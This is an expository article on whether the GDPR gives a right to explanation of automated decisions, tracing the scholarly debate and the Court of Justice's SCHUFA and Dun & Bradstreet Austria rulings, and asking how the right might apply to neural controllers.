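# The GDPR's right to explanation and the explanation of neural controllers

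## What does the GDPR say about automated decisions, and what is a learned controller?

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs what companies, public bodies and other organisations may do with information about people. A few of its provisions deal with decisions that a computer makes about a person with no real human involvement, such as refusing a loan. Lawyers and computer scientists have argued since 2016 over whether those provisions give the person a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's highest court held that they do, for a limited class of decisions.

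Most of the examples in that argument were loans, credit scores and job applications. But programs trained from data also steer cars and move robots, and the engineers who build them often cannot fully explain why a machine braked or swerved. Does a right developed around credit scoring cover these machines? If not, could anyone get a true account of their actions another way? The answers depend partly on the wording of a few articles and partly on how the machines work.

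### The regulation and its enforcers

The GDPR is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive takes effect through national laws. The EU adopted it on 27 April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers the automated processing of personal data, which is any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, from a name, a location or some other detail. That person is the data subject. The organisation (occasionally an individual) that decides why and how to process the data is the data controller, and it has most of the duties. Firms outside the EU must also comply if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities, or national security. Police and prosecutors have a separate law.

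Every member state has an independent data protection authority, which hears complaints and can make a data controller provide all the information it needs for its work. Either side can challenge the authority's decision in the national courts. A national court that is unsure what the GDPR means can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which interprets EU law for all member states and then returns the case to the national court.

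Getting an explanation can take years. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, "CK" in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company behind the assessment to tell her about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to do so on the ground that the company had already told her enough. CK went to court over this, and in 2022 that court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which answered more than five years after the 2019 judgment.

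The GDPR consists of 173 numbered introductory paragraphs, called recitals, followed by 99 articles, which contain the binding rules. The recitals give the reasons for the rules and can help a court interpret an unclear article, but they impose no obligations of their own. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) quotes a 1989 Court of Justice case, which held that a recital "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". This distinction matters because the GDPR's only explicit mention of a right to an explanation is in a recital.

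### The provisions one by one

Article 22(1), the central provision, gives people a right to be free of decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if these have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Below, "solely automated decision" means a decision of this kind. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, economic situation, health, behaviour, location or movements. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the cancelling of a contract and the refusal of a social benefit as examples of legal effects. In joint guidelines of 2017, the national data protection authorities took the view that a person who merely rubber-stamps a computer's output does not count as human involvement. They also read Article 22(1) as a ban that binds data controllers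 whether or not anyone invokes it.

On either reading, the second paragraph contains large exceptions. A data controller may take solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the data subject, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the data subject's explicit consent. A bank that approves or rejects online loan applications by computer would usually rely on contractual necessity or explicit consent.

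Under the third paragraph, a data controller that relies on contract or consent must put suitable safeguards in place. These must at least allow the data subject to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision instead, the statute must provide the safeguards. The fourth paragraph allows solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and in both cases it requires safeguards.

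The list in Article 22(3) does not include an explanation, but three earlier provisions in the same chapter require the data controller to provide information. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the data controller collects data directly from the person, Article 14(2)(g) when it gets the data from somewhere else, and Article 15(1)(h) when the person asks. All three use the same words to require the data controller to disclose that solely automated decision-making exists and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance of the processing and its envisaged consequences for the data subject. Article 12(1) adds that the information must be concise, intelligible and in plain language, so a data controller cannot meet this duty by providing only code.

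The three provisions differ in timing. A company gives notice under Article 13 when it collects the data, normally before it has decided anything. Under Article 14, it may give notice up to a month after obtaining the data. A person can make a request under Article 15 at any time, including after receiving the refusal letter.

Recital 71, a commentary on Article 22, gives two examples of automated decisions, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. It says that automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child, and that data controllers should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct inaccuracies and prevent discriminatory effects. Like Article 22(3), it lists human intervention, a chance to express a point of view and a chance to challenge the decision as safeguards. It adds "specific information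 to the data subject" and the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

The binding articles require meaningful information about the logic, while a non-binding recital mentions an explanation of the decision. The scholarly dispute began over the difference between those two phrases.

### Where the rule came from

The idea of restricting automated decisions dates back at least to the 1970s, when a French newspaper revealed a government plan, known as SAFARI, to link the state's files on every citizen through a single identifier. The scandal led to a data protection law, which parliament passed in December 1977 and which is dated 6 January 1978. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, recounts that the government's draft restricted automated decisions only in courts and public administration, and that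 parliament extended the restriction to private bodies. The legislators had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". They were mostly worried about the future, since hardly any machine of the time could have taken such decisions.

The text they adopted was in some respects stricter than today's. Article 2 of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour even partly on an automated profile, and barred administrative and private bodies from basing one solely on such a profile. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning (*raisonnements*) used in automated processing whose results were used against them. French law thus included the right to know the reasoning used in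 automated processing, in a binding article, almost forty years before the GDPR.

The EU took up the French rule in its Data Protection Directive of 1995. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated, for instance, their creditworthiness or conduct. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, finds two worries in the European Commission's papers. The Commission feared that institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" and leave them no say in the outcome, and that officials would defer to a computer's output because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character".

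Article 12(a) of the Directive, a predecessor of the GDPR's information duties, also entitled data subjects to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Bygrave concluded from this in 2000 that organisations using such systems must understand the logic themselves and keep it documented. The documents should show at least which categories of data the system uses and what role each plays. This is fairly easy to do for a points table that scores loan applicants, but much harder for a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings that are produced by training and not chosen by a person.

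The GDPR kept most of this. Wachter and colleagues point out that the Directive named only one safeguard, the chance to express one's views. Article 22 added human intervention and the right to contest the decision. It also loosened the rule by adding explicit consent as a ground for automated decisions. The Directive's "knowledge of the logic" became "meaningful information about the logic" in the GDPR.

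The wording may change again. On 21 October 2026 the member states' governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The package is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position around February 2027, and the institutions will negotiate after that (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Britain kept a copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, but since February 2026 its version has generally permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards.

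### Two distinctions

People who argue about a "right to explanation" often mean different things by it. Wachter and colleagues distinguish these meanings by what the explanation covers and when the person gets it.

A general explanation may cover how a system works overall, called system functionality: the types of data it takes in, its criteria, the structure of its model, and what its output is for. A specific explanation may cover one outcome, including the weight that each factor carried in that person's case or the group of people with whom the system compared them. The person gets an explanation either before the decision (*ex ante*, in the legal literature) or after it (*ex post*).

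Their example is a credit score. Before scoring an applicant, a company can tell her in general terms which kinds of data it considers, that it uses them to assign a score, and that lenders may use the score to set an interest rate. Once the score exists, the company can also tell her what it is, which of her data went into it and how much each item counted, information that did not exist before the decision.

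Wachter and colleagues note one exception. If the model is simple and the company publishes all of it, an applicant can work out her own result in advance. Suppose a lender adds 5 points for each year at the current address and subtracts 40 for each missed payment. Someone with six years and one missed payment can see before applying that these two items will lower her score by 10 points, and why. The general explanation of such a model already contains every specific one. The more complicated the model, the less a general description reveals about any single case, and for a neural network it reveals almost nothing.

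### Learned controllers

In engineering, a controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. The controller in a household thermostat follows a simple rule that a person wrote and anyone can understand. It repeatedly reads the temperature and switches the heating on if the room is colder than the setting.

A learned controller does the same kind of job with a rule that nobody wrote. In mathematical terms it is a function, usually written π, from observations to actions. At each time step *t* the machine's sensors deliver an observation *oₜ*, and the controller returns an action:

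*aₜ = π(oₜ)*

The action changes the machine's situation, the sensors pick up the change as the next observation *oₜ₊₁*, and the loop starts over. Many real controllers also use a memory of earlier observations. In a car that keeps itself in its lane, the observation is a camera image and the action is a steering angle. Many times a second, the car moves a little, the next image looks slightly different, and the controller produces a new angle.

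A learned controller gets its function π from training. Engineers may collect recordings of human drivers and adjust π until its steering matches theirs. Or they may run π repeatedly, often in a simulator, and adjust it to raise a score given for staying in the lane. If π is a neural network, the controller is called a neural controller. Its makers can print out every number in the network and still be unable to say which feature of the road made the car drift left.

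The two distinctions drawn for the credit score also apply to a car's controller. One can describe in general how the controller was trained and which sensors feed it, or ask why it braked at one junction on one afternoon. But the loop makes it harder to tell which output needs explaining. A scoring system produces one number per applicant, while a neural controller produces thousands of outputs on a short drive. Most are trivial on their own, but each affects the observations that follow, so a slight steering error may cause a collision several seconds later.

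A learned controller is unrelated to the "controller" of the GDPR, which Article 4(7) defines as the person, company, public authority or other body that "determines the purposes and means of the processing of personal data". If a delivery company runs a fleet of pavement robots and decides what happens to the footage from their cameras, the company will normally be the data controller, while the network that steers each robot is a learned controller. German has separate words, *Verantwortlicher* for the legal role and *Regler* for the device. In English it is safest to write "data controller" in full every time. The duties in Articles 13 to 15 and 22 fall on the data controller alone, so a person who wants to know why a machine acted as it did would have to ask the company, which would have to obtain the answer from the network.

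## Did the GDPR's text create a right to explanation?

The phrase "right to explanation" entered the debate through a short workshop paper for machine learning researchers, *EU regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. In it, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the GDPR would let a user "ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision that was made about them".

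They gave the legal basis in a few sentences. They noted that the article on automated decisions requires safeguards but names only human intervention, while the recitals add an explanation of the decision. But they had mistakenly reprinted Article 11 of the separate directive for police and prosecutors, which the EU adopted on the same day as the GDPR. The GDPR's own Article 22 also lets people contest a decision, and this later became one of the best arguments for a right to explanation.

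Goodman and Flaxman later revised their paper, dropping the recital and relying on Articles 13 and 14, which contain the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, suppose that they did so because a recital cannot impose a requirement. Selbst and Powles add that Goodman and Flaxman still overlooked Article 15, which uses the same words and has no deadline.

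Goodman and Flaxman were more interested in what the right would require of engineers. They thought an adequate explanation must at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. A reader should be able to tell whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant, and which features matter most. This is easy with linear models, but they thought neural networks posed "perhaps the biggest challenge". The GDPR's information duties would reduce corporate secrecy, and its plain-language requirement would help people who cannot read code, but neither would resolve the mismatch between mathematics in thousands of dimensions and the way people reason.

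Journalists, a committee of the British parliament and the British data protection authority soon wrote about the right as well. Wachter and colleagues wrote the first full rebuttal, finishing a draft in December 2016 and posting it in January 2017. Their title denies a right to explanation outright, but they argued only that the GDPR does not entitle a person, after an automated decision, to the reasons for that particular decision. They found no such right in Article 22 read with Recital 71, in the notices that Articles 13 and 14 require, or in the right of access under Article 15.

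### Article 22 and its recital

Recital 71 lists an explanation of the decision alongside the three safeguards in Article 22(3). Wachter and colleagues argue that the recital cannot supply the right missing from the article, because the article's minimum safeguards leave no ambiguity for it to resolve. They also appeal to the rule of law, arguing that an authority should not be able to fine a data controller for breaching a duty that the law never clearly stated. Fines for infringing people's rights under the GDPR can reach 4% of the controller's worldwide annual turnover.

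Brkan, in *Do Algorithms Rule the World?*, responds that the same paragraph requires "at least" the three safeguards, so a court could add a fourth without contradicting it. The Court of Justice regularly uses recitals to interpret articles and refuses only when a recital would override the article. Brkan also points to *Google Spain*, the 2014 judgment that established the "right to be forgotten", in which the Court combined several provisions of the old Data Protection Directive to construct a right that none of them spelled out. Brkan argues that the Court should read Articles 13, 14, 15 and 22 together in the same way, whereas Wachter and colleagues read them one at a time.

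Brkan is right that the wording leaves the list open. But this shows only that a court may add an explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had already conceded when they wrote that later case law could read one into the "suitable measures" that Article 22(3) requires. Their point about fines has some force, but it applies mainly to punishment, because a court can order a company to give an explanation without fining it for not having known that it had to.

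### What the drafters did

Wachter and colleagues also infer from the GDPR's drafting history that the legislators chose to make the explanation non-binding. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to an explanation. In November 2013, a committee of the European Parliament proposed adding one to the binding article. It would have entitled people to have a human assess their case and to receive "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", and would have covered decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The member states' governments, in their draft of December 2014, put the explanation in a recital instead of the article. The final text did the same and left out "predominantly".

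Selbst and Powles think this infers too much. Negotiators made and dropped many proposals, and they may have left an explanation out of Article 22 because they believed Articles 13 to 15 already provided one. Brkan reads the same record as a compromise. If legislators had wanted no right at all, they could have deleted it from the recital too. By keeping it there, they left the decision to the Court. The drafts are consistent with all three accounts because they show where the words ended up but not why.

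Parliament's draft does not make clear what a company would have had to explain. The "assessment" in that draft is a human's, so the explanation would concern the decision reached after a person had looked at the case. The phrase reappears in Recital 71, after the right to human intervention. Goodman and Flaxman inserted "algorithmic" before "assessment" when they quoted the recital, while Selbst and Powles inserted "human" when they quoted the rejected draft. If the recital also refers to a human assessment, the GDPR's only mention of an explanation may mean that the human reviewer must give reasons, which is much easier than explaining a neural network. The drafting history is therefore weak evidence for either side.

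### Notices given before any decision

Articles 13 and 14, unlike the recital, are binding. But Wachter and colleagues argue that these articles require only a general description of how a system works, because a company normally sends the required notices before it has made any decision and can't yet describe anything more specific. They call this the timeline problem. They add that both articles refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not to paragraph 3, which contains the safeguards. Brkan replies that the duty applies "at least" in the cases named, which again leaves a court some room to interpret it more broadly.

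Selbst and Powles reject this argument's distinction between general and specific explanations. A trained model is generally deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output, and it applies the same rules to every applicant. They argue that a company that can explain how its model works can therefore explain the result for any one person by running that person's data through the model, and can do so as soon as it has the data.

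This is correct for a short table of points. With a neural network, however, determinism guarantees only that the company can reproduce a refusal, not that it can explain it. Brkan makes this distinction when discussing "procedural regularity", computer scientists' term for proof that a company applied the same fixed rules to everyone and that others can reproduce the outcome. Such proof does not tell an applicant why the rules led to her refusal. Selbst and Powles acknowledge in a footnote that engineers often cannot explain machine learning systems at either level.

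Selbst and Powles are more convincing about averages. A company can test a model from outside and report how much each kind of data matters across all applicants, but this information is useful only to typical applicants. Suppose missed payments matter most on average, but the model rejected one woman for moving house four times in two years, though she had never missed a payment. A general account that stresses missed payments would be true but useless to her. The right to meaningful information belongs to each data subject, so, Selbst and Powles argue, a company cannot satisfy it with information that is meaningful only to other people.

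### Requests made after the decision

The right of access was the hardest of the three for Wachter and colleagues to dismiss. A person can ask under Article 15 after the refusal letter has arrived, so timing does not rule out a specific explanation, and they relied on the wording instead. They argued that Article 15(1)(h) should mean the same as Articles 13 and 14 because it repeats them word for word. It contains the phrase "envisaged consequences", which points to the future, and the German version refers to the consequences that the data controller intends. They also argued that the legislators could have used the words of Recital 71 if they had wanted to grant an explanation of a decision already taken.

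Selbst and Powles object that this argument is circular. Wachter and colleagues read the phrase narrowly in Articles 13 and 14 because of when those notices go out, then applied the same reading to Article 15, where that reason is absent. The objection is sound, but it does not explain the word "envisaged". Selbst and Powles offer two readings of that part of the sentence without choosing between them. It may create a separate duty to say what will follow from the result, such as a higher interest rate. Or it may narrow the phrase before it, so that the company must describe how its logic treats this particular person.

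Wachter and colleagues also looked at how member states had applied the 1995 Directive's right to know the logic. In France and Britain, a company had to name the factors it considered but not their exact weights. Their best example is Germany, whose data protection act gave people turned down by a computer a right to hear the main reasons. The same section also extended the right of access to cover the "logical structure" of the processing. If access to the logic had already included the reasons, the German legislature would not have needed a separate right to the reasons.

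The decisions that Wachter and colleagues found are less helpful to their argument. In January 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, did not have to reveal the formula behind its scores, including the weights and the comparison groups. But the court regarded the score as preparation for a human's decision, so it did not rule on what the law requires for fully automated decisions. Austria's data protection commission once said that the logic includes the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets, but it said so hypothetically because the complainant had invoked a different provision. Selbst and Powles dismiss these decisions as non-binding readings, from two countries, of little-used provisions that the GDPR has since replaced. Wachter and colleagues admit that courts had hardly tested the Directive's right in more than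 twenty years.

Both sides cite the GDPR's change of wording, from "knowledge" of the logic to "meaningful information" about it, as support. Wachter and colleagues think the new wording is weaker and requires only general information about how a company uses automation. They conclude that the GDPR may protect people less than some earlier national laws did. Selbst and Powles call that reading "unfathomable", given how many other rights the GDPR strengthened, and object that Wachter and colleagues never examine the word "meaningful".

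According to Wachter and colleagues, the GDPR does grant a limited "right to be informed". A person may learn that a company makes automated decisions and how its system works in general, within limits that protect trade secrets. They cite Recitals 47 and 63 for these limits. Selbst and Powles find it striking that Wachter and colleagues rely on these recitals after setting Recital 71 aside on the grounds that recitals are not binding.

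The scope of the right also depends on which article contains it. Article 22(3) does not cover decisions authorised by statute, so a right derived from it would not help someone whose benefits a computer had stopped under a statute, unless that statute itself provided for an explanation. Article 15 applies to all solely automated decisions, including unlawful ones.

### What a person needs the information for

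The strongest replies rely more on the purpose of the provisions than on single words. Selbst and Powles argue that information about the logic must be meaningful to the person who asks for it, who is probably not an engineer. They would judge the information by what it enables her to do. At a minimum, it must let her exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. For example, someone refused a flat by a computer should learn enough to tell whether she has a discrimination claim.

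They considered a test based on personal autonomy but set it aside. People differ in how much they need to know to feel in control of their lives, and a company's concrete interest in its trade secrets would tend to outweigh such a vague interest. They also opposed any fixed format for explanations, because even a rule that companies must state the main factors behind a decision might exclude neural networks that someone could usefully explain in another way. The translations support some flexibility, since the French and Dutch versions promise "useful" information and the German version uses a word closer to "informative".

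Despite this flexibility, they accept that if a technology cannot provide what the law requires, nobody may use it for these decisions unless the law changes.

Malgieri and Comandé (2017) reach a similar position in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, where "legibility" means both transparency and comprehensibility. Under their reading, a company must disclose how its algorithm works and how the company uses it, in a form that the person can understand unaided. Like Brkan, they read Articles 13 to 15 and 22 as one system. Their term avoids some of the dispute over what counts as an explanation, but a court would still have to decide how much a company must disclose for its algorithm to be legible.

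The most direct argument for a right to explanation rests on the right to contest a decision, which Article 22(3) grants in binding text. A person who does not know why she was refused cannot say what was wrong with the refusal, so the law must also entitle her to reasons if she is to use that right. Brkan calls a right to contest without reasons "an empty shell" and credits the point also to Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, who considered Article 22 stronger on its face than the Directive's rule but doubted that it would change much in practice.

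The argument depends on what "contest" means. Wachter and colleagues note that Britain's act of 1998 let people demand a new decision from the company but gave them no way to check the first one. If contesting a decision only means asking for a new one, people can do it without an explanation. Brkan reads it as challenging the substance of the decision. This fits the GDPR better, because Article 22(3) already provides for human intervention and the right to contest ought to add something to that. Wachter and colleagues thought the rights in Article 22(3) might well be meaningless to someone who cannot understand the decision, and they rated this argument among the two most likely routes by which courts might one day establish a right to explanation.

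Brkan also argues that a company should ideally disclose the data it used, the factors that influenced the decision, their relative importance and a reasonable explanation of the decision in words. Brkan expects that technical obstacles and trade secrets would leave only the explanation in words. Brkan argues that a right to explanation should exist at least for decisions based on sensitive data, where a person has most reason to suspect bias.

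### The regulators' guidelines

While this argument was going on, the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of the national data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on automated decisions in October 2017 and a revised version in February 2018. It conceded that machine learning can be hard to understand but did not accept this as an excuse for failing to give people information about the logic involved. According to the passage quoted in Oxford Law Blogs (2018), a company should find "simple ways" to tell people the rationale behind a decision or the criteria it relied on, but need not always attempt a complex explanation of its algorithms or disclose them in full.

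Under the draft, companies would also usually have to provide the categories of data and their source, and explain how they built any profile, why it is relevant, and how they use it in a decision about the person. Mathematical detail would seldom help the person, but companies should supply it where experts need it to check the system.

The draft contained support for both sides of the dispute. It said that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis", which is the argument from the right to contest. But it also said that Article 15 concerns oversight in general and does not imply a right to have a "particular decision" explained. Selbst and Powles quote both passages and acknowledge that the second favours their opponents. The revision kept this tension. It called for information full enough for people to understand the reasons for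 a decision, but its section on access requests still referred to general information, such as the factors a system takes into account and their weight "on an aggregate level", meaning averages that do not explain the decision about an unusual applicant.

Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, reads the articles, the recital and the guidelines together and finds a right to explanation in them. The recital and guidelines do not bind courts, but they show companies how the authorities that can fine them understand the law, and a cautious company will follow them. Kaminski adds that the debate over individual explanations drew attention away from the GDPR's other rules on automated decisions, which amount to a substantial system for holding companies to account. The argument is persuasive about how companies would behave, but it does not establish what Article 15 means in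 court, particularly since the guidelines' passage on that article leans towards general information.

### How much was really in dispute

Much of the disagreement concerned the meaning of "explanation". Wachter and colleagues describe their right to be informed as a limited right to an explanation of how a system functions. Selbst and Powles reply that a right to one kind of explanation is a right to explanation, and that a paper that accepts such a right should not have a title denying that any exists. They feared that the first company to face such a claim in court would cite the title. SSRN, a research repository, has recorded about 15,000 downloads of the paper and 2,500 of the reply. Later in 2017, Wachter and Mittelstadt repeated in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation.

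The two camps disagreed about the label "right to explanation" but agreed on much of the substance. Both accepted that Recital 71 creates no right by itself, and that Articles 13 to 15 oblige companies to say something intelligible about how their systems decide. Neither thought that a company must publish its code or explain its model completely, and both expected courts and regulators to settle the rest. Wachter and colleagues did not oppose a right to explanation. They recommended first that legislators write the right suggested by Recital 71 into Article 22(3) if they wanted it to exist, and they also wanted outside auditors to examine systems that companies keep secret. Others doubted the value of such a right. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, thought an explanation was unlikely to fully remedy the harm that algorithms do.

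The disagreement was over whether a company must explain its decision about a particular person or only how its system works in general. The wording of the articles does not settle this. "At least" leaves room for a specific explanation, "envisaged" counts somewhat against one, and the drafting history fits either view. The purpose of the provisions favours a specific explanation, because people are given information so that they can check and challenge automated decisions about them, and a general description is often not enough for that. But lawyers disagree about how far a provision's purpose can extend the meaning of its text, and in May 2026 Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, still called the right "fundamental – yet controversial". By then the Court of Justice had ruled, on the basis of Article 15, on CK's request to know why a computer had rated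 her a poor risk.

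## What did the Court of Justice decide?

In December 2022 the president of the Court of Justice suspended CK's case until the Court had decided *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a dispute about the German credit agency. CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet only if a company that calculates a score takes a solely automated decision even when its client issues the refusal.

### SCHUFA: a score can be a decision

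A lender had turned down a woman, called "OQ" in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said its clients made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

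The Wiesbaden court had noticed that the law would leave a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then demand the logic involved from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision, and the lender could not provide it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score it received.

The Court of Justice closed this gap in its judgment of 7 December 2023 (Noguera, *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, 2024). It divided Article 22(1) into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the third condition, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court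 concluded that calculating a score is itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In 2014, under the older law, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken the opposite view and treated SCHUFA's scores as preparation for a human's decision. Noguera writes that companies had also assumed they could avoid Article 22 by having an employee take the final step.

The ruling also put the legality of the scoring business in doubt. The Court confirmed that Article 22(1) is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it, so SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. The only one that might apply was authorisation by statute, under a section of the German data protection act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this section was compatible with EU law, partly because it regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them. The Court of Justice left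 that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that a statute authorising automated decisions must provide at least the three safeguards that Article 22(3) lists for decisions based on contract or consent.

The Court did not decide what OQ was entitled to learn. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, points out that the main question in *SCHUFA* did not concern Article 15(1)(h), so the Court did not interpret that provision. In January 2024 the Vienna court told the Court of Justice that it still needed answers, and CK's case resumed.

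### What the company told CK

Dun & Bradstreet, then called Bisnode Austria, had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting" in it. On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived at the score. The court found that the company had breached Article 15(1)(h) by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not properly explaining why it could not. The company told her nothing more after the ruling, but the City of Vienna considered that it had done enough.

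There were also signs that the information was false. The score the company disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the phone operator had refused her because of an assessment that rated her a poor risk.

CK challenged the City's refusal to enforce the judgment before the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court. That court first had to work out what exactly it would be forcing the company to do, and it appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that CK should get:

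- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula for the score;
- the value that the company had given her for each factor; and
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same number of points.

The expert also thought the company should hand over a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could test whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court agreed that only this much information would allow anyone to verify the company's account. It worried that without such a check a company could answer every request with false information, which would make the right of access useless.

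### From Article 15 to a right to an explanation

The Court of Justice of the EU answered on 27 February 2025. As usual, it considered the wording of the provision, then its context and purpose.

Some translations of "meaningful information" stress that the information should be useful or relevant, and others that it should be important. The English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It took the same approach to "logic", which the Czech version renders as "procedure" and the Polish as "principles". The wording of Article 15(1)(h) therefore covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a company uses personal data to obtain a specific result automatically.

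On context, the Court noted that Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase as Article 15 and that the three provisions form a whole. Wachter and colleagues had relied on this parallel to argue that Article 15 covers only what a company could say before making a decision. The Court did not draw that conclusion, and it discussed neither the argument nor its strongest textual support, the word "envisaged". The context mattered to the Court chiefly because Article 12(1) requires all this information to be concise and intelligible.

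The argument from purpose was decisive. People have a right of access so that they can check that their data are correct and that the processing is lawful. The Court held that, for solely automated decisions, the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people exercise their rights under Article 22(3) to express a view and contest the decision. Those rights cannot fully protect someone who does not understand the reasons for the decision before contesting it. Brkan and others had argued the same in 2017.

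The Court cited Recital 71 only at this point, as showing that a person must have a right to an explanation of a solely automated decision. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The right thus comes from a binding article, and the recital only helps to interpret it.

Even so, the Court read the recital generously. In the English text, the safeguards "should" include an explanation, but the Court wrote "must". It also applied the recital to the automated decision itself, without addressing the words "after such assessment", which may refer to a human's review. It did not mention the drafting history either.

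### Neither the formula nor every step

CK was therefore entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The Court held that a company cannot provide this by merely sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. It must describe the process so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds "and how they have been used", which is missing from the corresponding paragraph of the English judgment. The release is not binding, but a company could hardly explain a procedure without saying how it used the data.

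The Court did not go through the expert's list item by item. The formula would not be enough by itself, and the Court quoted the regulators' guidelines, under which the GDPR does not necessarily require "disclosure of the full algorithm". CK's own data and her value for each factor fit the Court's test much better, because they are short and a layperson can follow them.

For profiling like CK's, the Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had promoted in 2017. If the company told CK that she would have passed had she been ten years older, she could not change her age, but she would know what to contest and might have grounds for a discrimination claim. She would still not know how the other factors had counted.

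The Court said only that a national judge might accept this. *Going beyond computer says no* (2026), an article in the *Tilburg Law Review*, concludes that the Court left open what counts as meaningful information.

### A true explanation, but no means of checking it

The words "actually applied" were especially important for CK because the company had apparently explained a calculation that nobody had used to refuse her. Even a clear explanation of that calculation would not satisfy Article 15(1)(h). The Court held that if the company had withheld the profile it prepared for the phone operator, CK could demand it as her own personal data. The company would also have to explain why its actual result differed from the "equal weighting" result it had reported to her.

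The Court did not give CK a way to check whether an explanation was true. It did not endorse the expert's list of other scores, and it answered the Vienna court's question about verification only by restating what the company must explain.

On this point the judges did not go as far as Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour had in his opinion of September 2024. Advocates General are members of the Court who recommend an answer before the judges rule, and the judges are free to disagree. The phrase "genuine right to an explanation" and the idea of combining the different translations both come from his opinion. According to JusGov (2024), a Portuguese research centre, the opinion cites an article by Tiago Sérgio Cabral on the legal bases for a right to explanation. Richard de la Tour also endorsed the main conclusions of Priit Pikamäe, the Advocate General in *SCHUFA*, who thought that companies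 must give people the reasons for a result but need not disclose the algorithm.

The Advocate General went further and argued that a person must be able to confirm an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The judges left this requirement out. The omission matters little for a simple table of points, because an applicant who knows her points can add them up. But a company that uses a neural network could give a clear and plausible explanation that does not reflect how the network produced its output, and the applicant would have no way of telling.

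### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's defence rested on trade secrecy, and Austria's data protection act generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret.

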